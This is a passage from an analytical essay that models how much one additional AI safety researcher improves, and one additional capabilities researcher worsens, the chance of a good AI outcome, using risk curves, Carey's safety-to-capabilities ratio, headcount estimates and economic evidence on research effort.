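where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are positive constants. The logarithms build in diminishing returns, because going from 100 safety researchers to 200 raises x by as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The constants set how strongly the balance responds to each field. One per cent more safety researchers raises x by about 0.01 × a, and one per cent more capabilities researchers lowers it by about 0.01 × b. (If you write the balance as the ratio S^a / C^b, whose logarithm is x, then a is the elasticity of that ratio with respect to safety effort, the percentage by which it grows when S grows by one per cent.)

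The probability of a good outcome is P = F(x), where F is the risk curve. It rises from 0 when the balance x is hopeless to 1 when it is very favourable. AI goes well if x is above some required level. Nobody knows that level, so F(x) is the probability that it is below x. The slope, F′(x), is therefore large when the required level could well be close to where the world is heading, and small when it almost certainly isn't.

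Differentiating P gives the expected effect of adding one person:

- One more safety researcher changes P by F′(x) × a/S.
- One more capabilities researcher changes P by −F′(x) × b/C.

The fractions a/S and b/C measure how far one person moves the balance, and they can be very different. F′(x) measures how much moving the balance changes the risk, and it is the same in both lines. If the outcome is overdetermined, the curve is nearly flat at x, so F′(x) and both effects are close to zero. If the curve slopes at x, neither effect is zero.

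The symmetry objection is right about someone who takes a capabilities job because they think the outcome is already settled, and who plans to take a safety job later. They are assuming that F′(x) is zero, but F′(x) also multiplies the effect of the safety job. They can't set it to zero for the first job and above zero for the second unless they expect the outcome to become less settled in between.

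Dividing one effect by the other cancels F′(x) and leaves aC/(bS), so the shape of the curve doesn't affect which job has the larger effect. Anyone who thinks the effects differ has to argue from the sizes of the two fields, the values of a and b, or some route to the outcome that x doesn't include.

### The logistic curve

The logistic curve is the easiest to calculate with. It is S-shaped, with a slope of P(1 − P), so it is steepest at P = 50 per cent and flattens towards both ends. Suppose, for illustration, that a = b = 1, that there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that the chance of success is 50 per cent. The slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so one more safety researcher adds 0.25/1,000, or 0.025 percentage points, and one more capabilities researcher takes away 0.25/10,000, or 0.0025 points. The real headcounts matter a great deal to a/S and b/C, but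 they don't change the curve.

If alignment is harder, the chance of success can be much lower with the same headcounts. The chance is 50 per cent if one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers is enough for even odds. If even odds would take 9.9 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the chance is 1 per cent. The slope there is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than at 50 per cent, so adding one researcher of either kind has about 25 times less effect.

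| Chance of a good outcome | One more safety researcher | One more capabilities researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | +0.025 points (1 in 4,000) | −0.0025 points (1 in 40,000) |
| 20 or 80 per cent | +0.016 points (1 in 6,250) | −0.0016 points (1 in 62,500) |
| 1 or 99 per cent | +0.00099 points (1 in 101,000) | −0.000099 points (1 in 1.01 million) |
| 0.01 or 99.99 per cent | +0.00001 points (1 in 10 million) | −0.000001 points (1 in 100 million) |

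If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, then in the top row one safety researcher's career saves two million lives in expectation, and one capabilities researcher's career loses 200,000. In the bottom row the figures are 800 and 80. The safety researcher's effect is ten times as large in every row because the capabilities field is ten times the size of the safety field.

So pessimism reduces the expected harm of a capabilities job by the same factor as the expected benefit of a safety job. If Rogero expected little from one more safety researcher only because no lab is on track to solve alignment, he would have to expect proportionately less harm from one more capabilities researcher. His complaints about commercial pressure inside labs are different, because they imply that a safety researcher there changes the balance very little. Optimism also reduces both effects, since the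 outcome is as nearly settled when the chance of success is 99 per cent as when it is 1 per cent. Someone who worries less about capabilities work because they expect alignment to be easy therefore has less reason to go into alignment.

### Log odds of survival

The logistic picture of AI risk owes much to a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people should aim to help it "die with dignity". He proposed measuring dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If P is the probability of survival, the odds are P/(1 − P), so a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 1 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 99. On a logistic curve, the log odds rise in a straight line with x.

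Using log odds therefore removes F′(x) from the comparison. With the illustrative headcounts, one more safety researcher adds 0.001 to the log odds whether the chance of success is 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and one more capabilities researcher subtracts 0.0001. Doubling the odds adds one bit. Yudkowsky joked that a project could double humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" and still gain a bit. In the model, doubling the number of safety researchers to 2,000 adds one bit.

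A reader who disagreed with most of the essay's claims about AI still liked this unit, because it lets optimists and pessimists agree about how good a piece of work is even when they disagree about how close the world is to the requirement. Suppose an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, a pessimist puts it at 99 per cent, and researchers then solve a problem that both thought important. The optimist might lower their estimate to 10 per cent, a drop of ten percentage points, and the pessimist to 98 per cent, a drop of one. But the odds of survival roughly double for both, from 4:1 to 9:1 for the optimist and from 1:99 to 2:98 for the pessimist.

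The same reader gave an argument for expecting a logistic curve. It assumes that success requires research above some threshold of quality, that people's uncertainty about the quality the field will reach follows a logistic distribution, and that more work shifts that whole distribution upwards. Each unit of quality then adds the same amount to the log odds of success, wherever the threshold is. This is a reason to find the curve plausible, but nobody has measured its shape.

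Log odds are a poor guide to how much a career matters, though, because survival depends on P itself. Yudkowsky adjusted his own effort to the slope of the curve. He wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 per cent, where the curve is steep, and that he now let himself try a little less hard. By the same reasoning, a capabilities researcher did more damage in those years than later.

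People are also unsure where on the curve the world is. Suppose a pessimist is 90 per cent sure that the chance of success is only 0.01 per cent, but admits a 10 per cent chance of having misjudged the problem so badly that the true figure is 50 per cent. One more safety researcher then has an expected effect of

0.9 × (1 in 10 million) + 0.1 × (1 in 4,000),

which is about 1 in 40,000. More than 99 per cent of that comes from the case in which the pessimist is wrong. The expected harm of one more capabilities researcher is about 1 in 400,000, and it comes from the same case. Doubt about one's own pessimism makes the safety job more worthwhile and the capabilities job more harmful, in the same proportion.

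### Corners, thresholds and large steps

So far we have assumed that the curve is smooth and that each person's contribution covers so little of it that we can treat that stretch as a straight line. If either assumption fails, equal steps can have different effects.

A curve with a corner has one slope to the left and another to the right. Safety researchers move the world to the right and capabilities researchers move it to the left, so at a corner their effects differ in size. For example, research might be unable to raise the chance of success above 60 per cent, because the remaining risk comes from wars and misuse that no alignment method would prevent. If the world is exactly where the curve levels off, one more capabilities researcher lowers the chance of success, even though one more safety researcher wouldn't raise it.

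The excuse for taking the capabilities job works only at the opposite kind of corner, where things can't get worse but can get better. Perhaps AI has a 20 per cent chance of going well without any safety research, and the world has just reached the amount of effort at which further work begins to help. Then the negligibility claim would hold only for the capabilities job, because a little more capabilities work would do no harm but a little more safety work would do some good.

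But a corner only matters to someone who knows how close the world is to it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be anywhere within 10 per cent of the corner, on either side, and one more safety researcher moves x by 0.001. Averaged over all those positions, a step of that length to the right gains only about 1 per cent more than an equal step to the left loses. The uncertainty smooths out the corner, and nobody knows the world's position to anywhere near 10 per cent. The same is true of a sharp threshold. In the toy case of 100 units of safety knowledge, one of the two researchers could be pivotal and the other harmless, but no one could tell which without knowing the final total to the unit.

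Thresholds can also come from decisions, and these can reverse the effect of safety work. Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 10 per cent, and its current estimate is 11 per cent. A new safety result lowers the estimate to 9 per cent, so the company releases the system, and the world runs a 9 per cent risk that it would have avoided for the time being. A company is likely to accept more risk than is good for everyone because it would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. When a safety result triggers a release like this, P falls as S rises, which the model rules out by assuming that F always rises. This breaks the symmetry in a way that counts against the safety job, but it doesn't excuse the capabilities job.

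Large contributions to safety and capabilities work can change the chance of success by different amounts because the logistic curve bends. At a 1 per cent chance of success, doubling the number of safety researchers raises the chance to 1.98 per cent, while doubling the number of capabilities researchers lowers it to 0.5 per cent, so the gain is about twice the loss. At 99 per cent, the gain is about half a point and the loss is almost a full point. At 50 per cent, both are 16.7 points. Anyone deciding about a whole laboratory has to take this into account. When the chance of success is low, it favours adding safety work over preventing an equal proportional increase in capabilities work.

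The difference between the gain and the loss hardly matters for one person. At 1 per cent, the gain from one more safety researcher exceeds the loss from an equal step the other way by a tenth of one per cent. Even for someone with the effect of a hundred ordinary safety researchers, the difference would be only about 10 per cent (a gain of 0.099 percentage points against a loss of 0.090).

### Much to save and little to ruin

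Another mistake is to judge each job only in the case where it could matter, which makes equal effects look unequal. The argument's wording makes this mistake easy. Premise (1) is about turning success into failure, which a person can do only if the world was going to succeed, and (3) is about turning failure into success.

Comparing one more safety researcher with ten more capabilities researchers makes the steps along the curve equal. If the chance of success without these people is 20 per cent, then out of a million equally likely futures, 200,000 are successes and 800,000 are failures. The slope is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so each step changes the outcome in 160 of the million.

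| | Safety researcher | Ten capabilities researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | 160 failures become successes | 160 successes become failures |
| Number of futures in which this could happen | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance, given that it could happen | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Chance overall | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 6,250 |

Capabilities work is as dangerous as safety work is useful, because a success is four times as likely to be reversed as a failure, but successes are also four times rarer. A world on course to succeed is probably succeeding narrowly and is easy to knock off course, while a world on course to fail may well be failing by a wide margin. Anyone who looks only at these conditional chances will wrongly conclude that capabilities work is four times as dangerous as safety work is useful.

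The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Someone who expects failure may reason that there are few good futures to ruin and many bad ones to save, so capabilities work is nearly harmless and safety work is still worth trying. They are counting the futures but forgetting how hard they are to change. At an 80 per cent chance of success, all these ratios reverse, and the overall effects of the two kinds of work remain equal.

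In 2022, Yudkowsky warned against the related habit of assuming that a clever scheme is feasible because everyone is dead anyway if it isn't. People who do this, he wrote, tend to make another such assumption when the next unpleasant fact comes up, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being the real one. A job-seeker does this by arguing that nothing matters if the labs can't solve alignment, so one may as well assume that they can and join one. It is legitimate to focus on the futures in which one's work matters, as long as one then multiplies by their probability and judges both jobs in the same futures. If it is a close call whether the labs solve alignment, faster capabilities work could make them fail.

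### Carey's ratio

Real jobs often contribute to both S and C. The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey proposed a model for people who worry that their safety research also speeds up capabilities. In his model, each researcher i contributes sᵢ to safety and cᵢ to capabilities. The world totals are s and c, and AI goes well if the ratio s/c is above 1/k for some constant k.

Nobody knows how high the ratio of safety to capabilities work (s/c) must be for success, so raising it improves the chance of success, as long as the required ratio could plausibly lie between the old value and the new one. Adding a project that contributes sᵢ to safety and cᵢ to capabilities changes the ratio from s/c to (s + sᵢ)/(c + cᵢ). The new ratio is higher exactly when sᵢ/cᵢ is greater than s/c, so a project helps if its own ratio of safety to capabilities is higher than the rest of the world's.

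Carey's example is a project that is half safety and half capabilities, in a world that puts 3 per cent of its effort into safety. If the world's effort is 100 units, the ratio of safety to capabilities work is 3/97, or 0.031. Adding a one-unit project raises the ratio to 3.5/97.5, or 0.036, so the project does good on balance even though half of it is capabilities work. Any project that is more than 3 per cent safety would do some good. Carey concluded that in such a world a typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about avoiding every contribution to capabilities and a bit more about how much they contribute to safety.

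He made exceptions for work that might speed up capabilities enough to cross even that 97 per cent barrier. For example, a technical researcher could become absorbed in a dangerous approach outside the current ways of building AI. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive might discover what drives progress and set off a trend towards riskier research. He thought similar worries about OpenAI's very large experiments could be justified.

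This is the risk-curve model with a = b = 1, since x is then the logarithm of s/c. Carey suggested spreading one's beliefs about the requirements evenly over their logarithms, and described the chance of success as rising linearly with s/c. If those beliefs are about the required ratio, the chance actually rises by the same amount with each doubling of s/c, but his rule for telling good projects from bad ones is the same either way. The bar is only 3 per cent because one more unit of work adds a third to the world's 3 units of safety work but only about 1 per cent to its 97 units of capabilities work. A pure capabilities job falls below the bar in any world that does some safety research, but a capabilities job that includes a modest amount of safety work could pass.

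One reader proposed a higher bar, which is to compare a project's mix of safety and capabilities work with that of the world's total effort over time, in the futures where the project is likely to matter. If success is a close call, it may be because the world recognised the risk late and moved heavily into safety. Suppose safety's share over the whole period is 20 per cent in those futures. A project that is half safety still helps, but one that is 10 per cent safety does harm, even though it exceeds today's 3 per cent.

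Another reader objected to the rule itself. If the average project does a lot of harm, doing somewhat less harm doesn't make a project good. Safety and capabilities work didn't look like "a symmetric race" to this reader, because even with 100 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, 100 capabilities researchers might still kill everyone before 10,000 safety researchers had a plan to prevent it.

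The example alone doesn't contradict Carey. Suppose AGI arrives once capabilities researchers have put in a total of K years of work, and a good outcome requires N years of safety work by then. C capabilities researchers take K/C years to finish. In that time S safety researchers put in S × K/C years, which is enough if S/C is at least N/K. So when both fields need a fixed amount of work, the outcome still depends on the ratio of their sizes, and Carey's k is K/N. If 10,000 safety researchers can't finish before 100 capabilities researchers do, the required ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is above 100. That would mean alignment is extremely hard, but it is consistent with the model.

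The objection is really to the assumption that a equals b, so that one per cent more safety researchers makes up for one per cent more capabilities researchers. That would be false if 10,000 safety researchers can't do a hundred times the work of 100, for instance because some of their research takes calendar time that extra people can't shorten. If a is 0.5 and b stays at 1, doubling both fields lowers the chance of success from 50 per cent to 41, whereas with a = b it would stay the same. An average project then does harm, as the reader suspected, and the bar in Carey's example rises from 3 per cent safety to about 6. With the illustrative headcounts, one more safety researcher adds 0.0125 percentage points at even odds instead of 0.025, while one more capabilities researcher still takes away 0.0025.

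This asymmetry doesn't excuse taking a capabilities job with a plan to do safety work later. As *a* falls, the later safety job does less good, while the capabilities job does just as much harm. But if safety researchers inside the labs barely move the balance and capabilities researchers do, Rogero can consistently think that safety jobs there achieve little and that taking a capabilities job is a grave mistake.

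### A fixed cut in risk per doubling

None of this determines how large a is. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate what one more safety researcher achieves. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, found only one earlier attempt, which Jordan Taylor published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. In some scenarios, Taylor gave the alignment field a 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field.

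A commenter pointed out that Taylor's calculation gives the average effect of a researcher, but someone choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more. With diminishing returns, the effect of one more is smaller than the average, because 500 people would have well over half the chance of success that 1,000 have. Parfit's fifth miner-lifter makes the same mistake when he claims a fifth of the credit. The commenter suggested assuming instead that, over some range, each doubling of the field's cumulative quality-adjusted effort cuts the risk by a fixed percentage. The commenter thought a cut of 5 to 10 per cent would give somewhat smaller results than Taylor's. Taylor then added a correction for diminishing returns to his spreadsheet.

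The cut is relative. If the risk is 50 per cent, a 5 per cent cut leaves 47.5. One more person among 1,000 adds about 1/693 of a doubling, so their effect is easy to compare with the logistic curve from before, if S now counts cumulative effort in equal units:

| Risk of catastrophe | Logistic curve, a = 1 | 5 per cent cut per doubling | 10 per cent cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 0.00099 points | 0.0073 points | 0.015 points |
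| 50 per cent | 0.025 points | 0.0037 points | 0.0076 points |
| 1 per cent | 0.00099 points | 0.000074 points | 0.00015 points |

At even odds, a safety researcher is three to seven times less effective under the commenter's rule than on the logistic curve with a = 1, where a doubling would cut the risk by a third. For a pessimist, the rule makes the researcher far more effective than the curve does. The rule cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, so work achieves the most when the risk is highest, whereas on the logistic curve work on a nearly hopeless problem achieves almost nothing until the odds improve.

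The commenter proposed the rule for a limited range, which doesn't extend to certain catastrophe. Applying it at a risk of 100 per cent would excuse capabilities work, because capabilities researchers couldn't raise the risk any further, while a doubling of safety effort would still lower it to 95 per cent. But there is no reason to think that the first doubling of effort on a hopeless problem achieves as much as any later one.

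Another participant doubted that any formula could describe what talented people produce. Someone might think that Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying what goes on inside neural networks, is a hundred times better than anyone else in safety and still couldn't solve the problem alone, but that a well-organised group of such people could. A hundredfold increase is nearly seven doublings. If each doubling cut the risk by 5 per cent, together they would remove only about 30 per cent of it. If people that good would succeed together, returns increase over part of the range, and each person's effect depends on whether the others join. The same could be true of a capabilities team.

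A better argument for counting in doublings is that nobody knows even roughly how big the problem is. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares it with past efforts on a roughly logarithmic scale, including the work of making steam engines reasonably safe between about 1700 and 1900. Suppose alignment could take anything from 1,000 researcher-years to about a million, with each doubling equally likely to be the one that suffices. That range contains ten doublings, so each adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. If the field has put in 15,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year adds about 1 chance in 100,000.

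Hazem was a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and starting a business to donate the profits. He built a calculator around the commenter's rule, with a default of 5 per cent per doubling, a figure he says nobody has measured. He estimates that a new graduate would add about 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years to a field total of roughly 15,000. With his default risk of 0.75 per cent, that would reduce the risk by about 1 in 16 million, before any allowance for who else might have taken the job.

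Hazem had attributed the 0.75 per cent to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group told him that its 2022 estimate had been 25 per cent, and he added a correction in May 2026. Using 25 per cent, the reduction is about 1 in 500,000. He also warned that other numbers in the piece were likely to be wrong, and he now endorses it only as an illustration of what a sceptic's assumptions imply. The error changed the answer by a factor of 33, but it would have changed the estimated harm of a capabilities job by the same factor. To estimate that harm, the calculator would need only a figure for how much each doubling of capabilities effort raises the risk.

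Yudkowsky replied to Hazem that making the effect positive was harder than making it large. He argued that nonsense work does harm by taking up attention, and that exaggerating results does harm by encouraging people to believe the problem is under control. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. Hazem wondered about modelling this as a 90 per cent chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, which still gives an average cut of 8 per cent.

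The risk curve can represent Dickens's worry. With 1,000 safety researchers, 10,000 capabilities researchers and a = b, a person who adds a full unit of safety work does net harm only if their results also advance capabilities more than ten ordinary capabilities researchers would. Most safety papers won't do that, though a technique that turns language models into far better products might. Yudkowsky's worry is harder to answer with headcounts, because a misleading result can reduce S without increasing C. Dickens advised people not to start a career in safety until they can explain why past work did harm and how theirs will avoid it.

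## How the size of each field changes what one more person adds

In the risk-curve model, one more safety researcher has aC/(bS) times the effect of one more capabilities researcher. If the elasticities are equal (a = b), this equals C/S, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher, which is ten in the example.

Some people use this ratio to defend taking a capabilities job without claiming that the job does no harm. In an online discussion of AI careers, one commenter recommended capabilities work to most junior people who worry about AI, as long as they avoid the most harmful employers. The commenter argued that mentors and funding for safety research are scarce, and that skills from capabilities work carry over to it. They added that, since about ten times as many people work on capabilities as on alignment, a year of capabilities work followed by a year of alignment work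 would reduce a person's impact by only 10 per cent.

If a year of safety work is worth 1, the capabilities year subtracts 0.1, so the two years together are worth 0.9. That is 10 per cent less than a year of safety work and a year of something irrelevant. Two years of safety work would be worth 2, so someone who could do that instead would give up more than half of their impact. The plan's value also depends heavily on the ratio between the two effects. If one more safety researcher has only twice the effect of one more capabilities researcher, the two years are worth 0.5, and if the effects are equal they are worth nothing.

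### Counting safety researchers

A count from September 2025 found about 600 people doing technical safety research full-time and another 500 working on policy, governance and advocacy. It was based on searching for safety organisations, visiting their websites and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. A similar count in 2022 found about 300 people in technical research and 100 in the other group. The number of technical researchers has grown by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate there would be roughly 730 by autumn 2026.

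Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 people in one place and 40 in the other. A university centre was listed with 10 people, but one of its members put its technical staff at about 18. An institute was listed with 25, but someone from it thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader noticed that the new count had also raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

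The count includes 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026) reported much higher figures in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. After the labs declined to provide numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. The firm found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic, according to the version of the column that Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Its broad definition of safety work included security and protecting users' mental health, and it counted fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave none of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key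 teams.

A 2026 count of research papers makes the field look larger still. Its authors had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 0.3 per cent of the 2019 papers as AI safety, compared with 8.3 per cent (999 of 11,979) of the 2026 papers, although one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year. The authors could retrieve 954 of the 2026 safety papers, and only 150 of these had a link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on their list. A count of safety organisations therefore misses most of the people who write safety papers, though many of them may spend only part of their time on safety.

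### Counting capabilities researchers

The 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted were among more than 11,000 employees at the four labs, but not all of the others are capabilities researchers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions and 28 per cent of OpenAI's. A small group can also do most of the work behind a major advance. Mint reports that about a dozen people at DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, did most of its Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

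At the other extreme, the field includes everyone who does machine-learning research. The conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions, so the 2026 papers came from about 40,000 to 60,000 submissions. I'll assume there are 100,000 researchers worldwide, which is a guess.

| Capabilities side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 people, if a tenth of the four labs' staff push the frontier | 600 technical researchers | 2 |
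| 10,600 other employees of the four labs | 1,100 people in technical and non-technical work | 10 |
| 10,980 conference papers on other subjects | 999 safety papers | 11 |
| 10,600 other employees of the four labs | 373 safety staff at the same labs | 28 |
| 100,000 machine-learning researchers | 600 technical researchers | 170 |

With equal elasticities, one more safety researcher has about 2 to 170 times the effect of one more capabilities researcher. If the odds of success are even and there are 600 safety researchers, one more raises the chance of success by 0.042 percentage points. One more capabilities researcher lowers it by 0.023 points if the capabilities field has 1,100 people, and by 0.00025 points if it has 100,000.

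The ratio may also be changing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Technical safety research grew by about a fifth a year. If lab staff doubled and safety research grew by 21 per cent, a ratio of 10 would become 16.5 within a year, although some of the new lab staff would work in sales rather than research.

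### Which count fits the job

Someone deciding whether to join a frontier lab can't justify using the widest definition of the capabilities field just because it minimizes their share. Suppose 1,100 people at the frontier produce 90% of the progress towards AGI, and the other 98,900 machine-learning researchers produce the remaining 10%. Each person at the frontier then contributes about 800 times as much as each person elsewhere. With 600 safety researchers and equal elasticities, one more safety researcher has about twice the effect of one more researcher at the frontier and about 1,600 times the effect of one more elsewhere. Treating all 100,000 capabilities researchers as interchangeable gives a ratio of about 170, which is far too high for a job at the frontier and far too low for one elsewhere.

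This helps 307th's PhD student, who was probably going to work far from the frontier, but not someone with an offer from a team that trains the most advanced models. Safety contributions can be just as uneven. Mint notes that Anthropic's constitution, a long document of moral guidelines for its Claude models, had one main author. If a few people do most of the useful safety work, a typical newcomer adds less than the average.

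For some decisions, it hardly matters exactly how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, has to consider that some of its graduates will go into capabilities work. One defender imagined it adding 500 people to each side of a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, which would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. Another participant guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, but didn't think 10 was unreasonable. In one survey of MATS alumni, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, almost two-fifths of them independently, and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities. With numbers like these, the programme does more good than harm even if the two kinds of researcher have equal effects. Someone who plans to split their time equally between the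 two kinds of work does more good than harm only if safety work has the larger effect.

### Does a smaller field mean a larger effect?

Joining a small field gives a researcher more influence only when returns diminish, for instance because the first researchers take the most promising problems. If every unit of safety work is equally useful, as in the earlier example with an unknown requirement, joining early adds no influence. A field may also be small because progress in it is hard. If a were a tenth of b, a tenfold difference in headcount would give the two jobs equal effects.

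Economists have some evidence on how progress in capabilities research responds to effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare the growth of research effort with that of algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. They assume that both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. A lasting 1 per cent increase in research effort would then eventually make algorithms 1 per cent more efficient.

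That figure is rough. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Another estimate, for all stages of training, is tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply that a 1 per cent increase in effort raises efficiency by 0.4 to 2.1 per cent in the long run.

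The ratio already accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes" and says that because of it, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

Researchers are only part of research effort, since labs also need computing power for experiments and for AI systems that help with the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much researchers matter using a standard result from economics. If a company spends its money efficiently, 1 per cent more of an input raises research effort by 1 per cent times that input's share of the total cost. Otherwise the company could get more research for the same money by spending less on one input and more on another. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. On that basis, 1 per cent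 more researchers means about 0.33 per cent more research effort. 307th's guess about a fifth of the field leaving implies a similar figure, between 0.23 and 0.47 per cent.

Researchers' salaries are also evidence against the claim that one more capabilities researcher makes no difference. A lab that pays researchers a third of its development budget presumably thinks they speed up its work.

A field whose research effort triples each year grows by 1 per cent about every three days. If researchers account for a third of that effort, keeping their number 1 per cent higher brings algorithmic progress forward by about a day. If 1 per cent of the field is 100 people, each of them brings progress forward by about a quarter of an hour.

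307th's figures implied two to four and a half hours per person. The estimates differ because I applied 307th's slowdown to a whole decade, whereas in the economists' model a slowdown fades. A field that falls behind still has easier discoveries ahead of it, so it partly catches up. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including Eth and Davidson (2025), suggesting that discoveries in AI software do get harder to make as the field advances.

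### People and computing power

A shortage of computing power could make an extra capabilities researcher much less useful. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labs can substitute researchers and computing power for each other. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

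When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily. But a realistic experiment takes more computing power as the best models grow, so they also counted the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. With that measure, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

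To see what this means for hiring, suppose that people initially account for a third of research costs. If a lab hires more of them but keeps everything else fixed, its research effort rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | 1 per cent more researchers | Twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.33 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1 | 0.33 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

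In the bottom row, the negligibility claim is true of capabilities researchers but may be false of safety researchers, as the excuse requires. But the claim stops being true of capabilities researchers if the lab buys more computing power with each new hire, which a lab that needed the two in fixed proportions would have good reason to do. For any elasticity of substitution above zero, a small enough percentage increase in staff still raises research effort by about a third of that percentage.

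We can't tell from the data which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate headcounts for researchers, and they assumed that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They say it isn't obvious which of their two models is correct. They also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for safety research. Economists can study capabilities research because they can measure the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. No similar measure exists for how close people are to controlling systems that don't exist yet. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, but progress on the problem may not have grown in proportion.

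The value of a could be higher than b because alignment theory and some interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside trained models) need relatively little computing power, so people may account for more of the progress there. It could be lower because safety researchers often lack a clear test of whether an idea works, and some of their research has to be done in sequence, so extra people can't speed it up. If a is somewhere between a third of b and three times b, a headcount ratio of 10 gives an effect ratio between about 3 and 30. A headcount ratio of 2 gives an effect ratio between about 0.7 and 6, so the capabilities researcher could have the larger effect.

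### Futures in which the outcome is close

Even an accurate count of today's researchers might give the wrong ratio, because the relevant ratio is the one in futures where the outcome could go either way. By then the world may have moved heavily into safety, as in the argument for a higher bar in Carey's model. That would reduce the advantage of safety jobs over capabilities jobs.

Suppose the number of safety researchers is equally likely to stay at 1,000 or rise to 5,000, and there are 10,000 capabilities researchers either way. On the logistic curve with a = b = 1, a 50 per cent chance of success with 5,000 safety researchers implies a chance of about 17 per cent with 1,000.

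| Future | Chance of success | One more safety researcher | One more capabilities researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safety researchers | 17 per cent | +0.0139 points | −0.0014 points |
| 5,000 safety researchers | 50 per cent | +0.0050 points | −0.0025 points |
| Average | 33 per cent | +0.0094 points | −0.0019 points |

The safety researcher's effect is now about five times the capabilities researcher's, rather than ten times. The ratio falls further if a world that doesn't turn towards safety has little chance of success, perhaps because companies also ignore the safety results they have. If that chance is 1 per cent, almost all of the capabilities researcher's expected effect comes from the future with 5,000 safety researchers, and the average ratio is 2.3.

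Whether this correction applies depends on why the outcome would be close. If it would be close because alignment is moderately easy, so that 1,000 people have about an even chance of solving it, the ratio in the futures that matter is still ten. People who are mainly unsure how hard alignment is can therefore stay near today's ratio, but those who think it is hard, and that success would take a great change in priorities, should use a lower one.

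Priorities may already be shifting toward safety. Safety's share of conference papers has risen steeply, and by one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. Some of them may not find jobs, though. And if the labs' research teams have grown as fast as their total staff, capabilities research has grown faster than safety research did in those 2025 figures.

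Someone who works on safety before such a turn might also help bring it about, for instance by demonstrating a danger that persuades a company to move people into safety work. The model leaves this out because it treats the size of each field as given. A persuasive demonstration could be worth much more than one extra person's share of the research.

### When AI systems do most of the research

Headcounts also become less informative as AI systems take over the work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported gain of roughly fourfold. Cunningham and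 colleagues think the size of these gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear.

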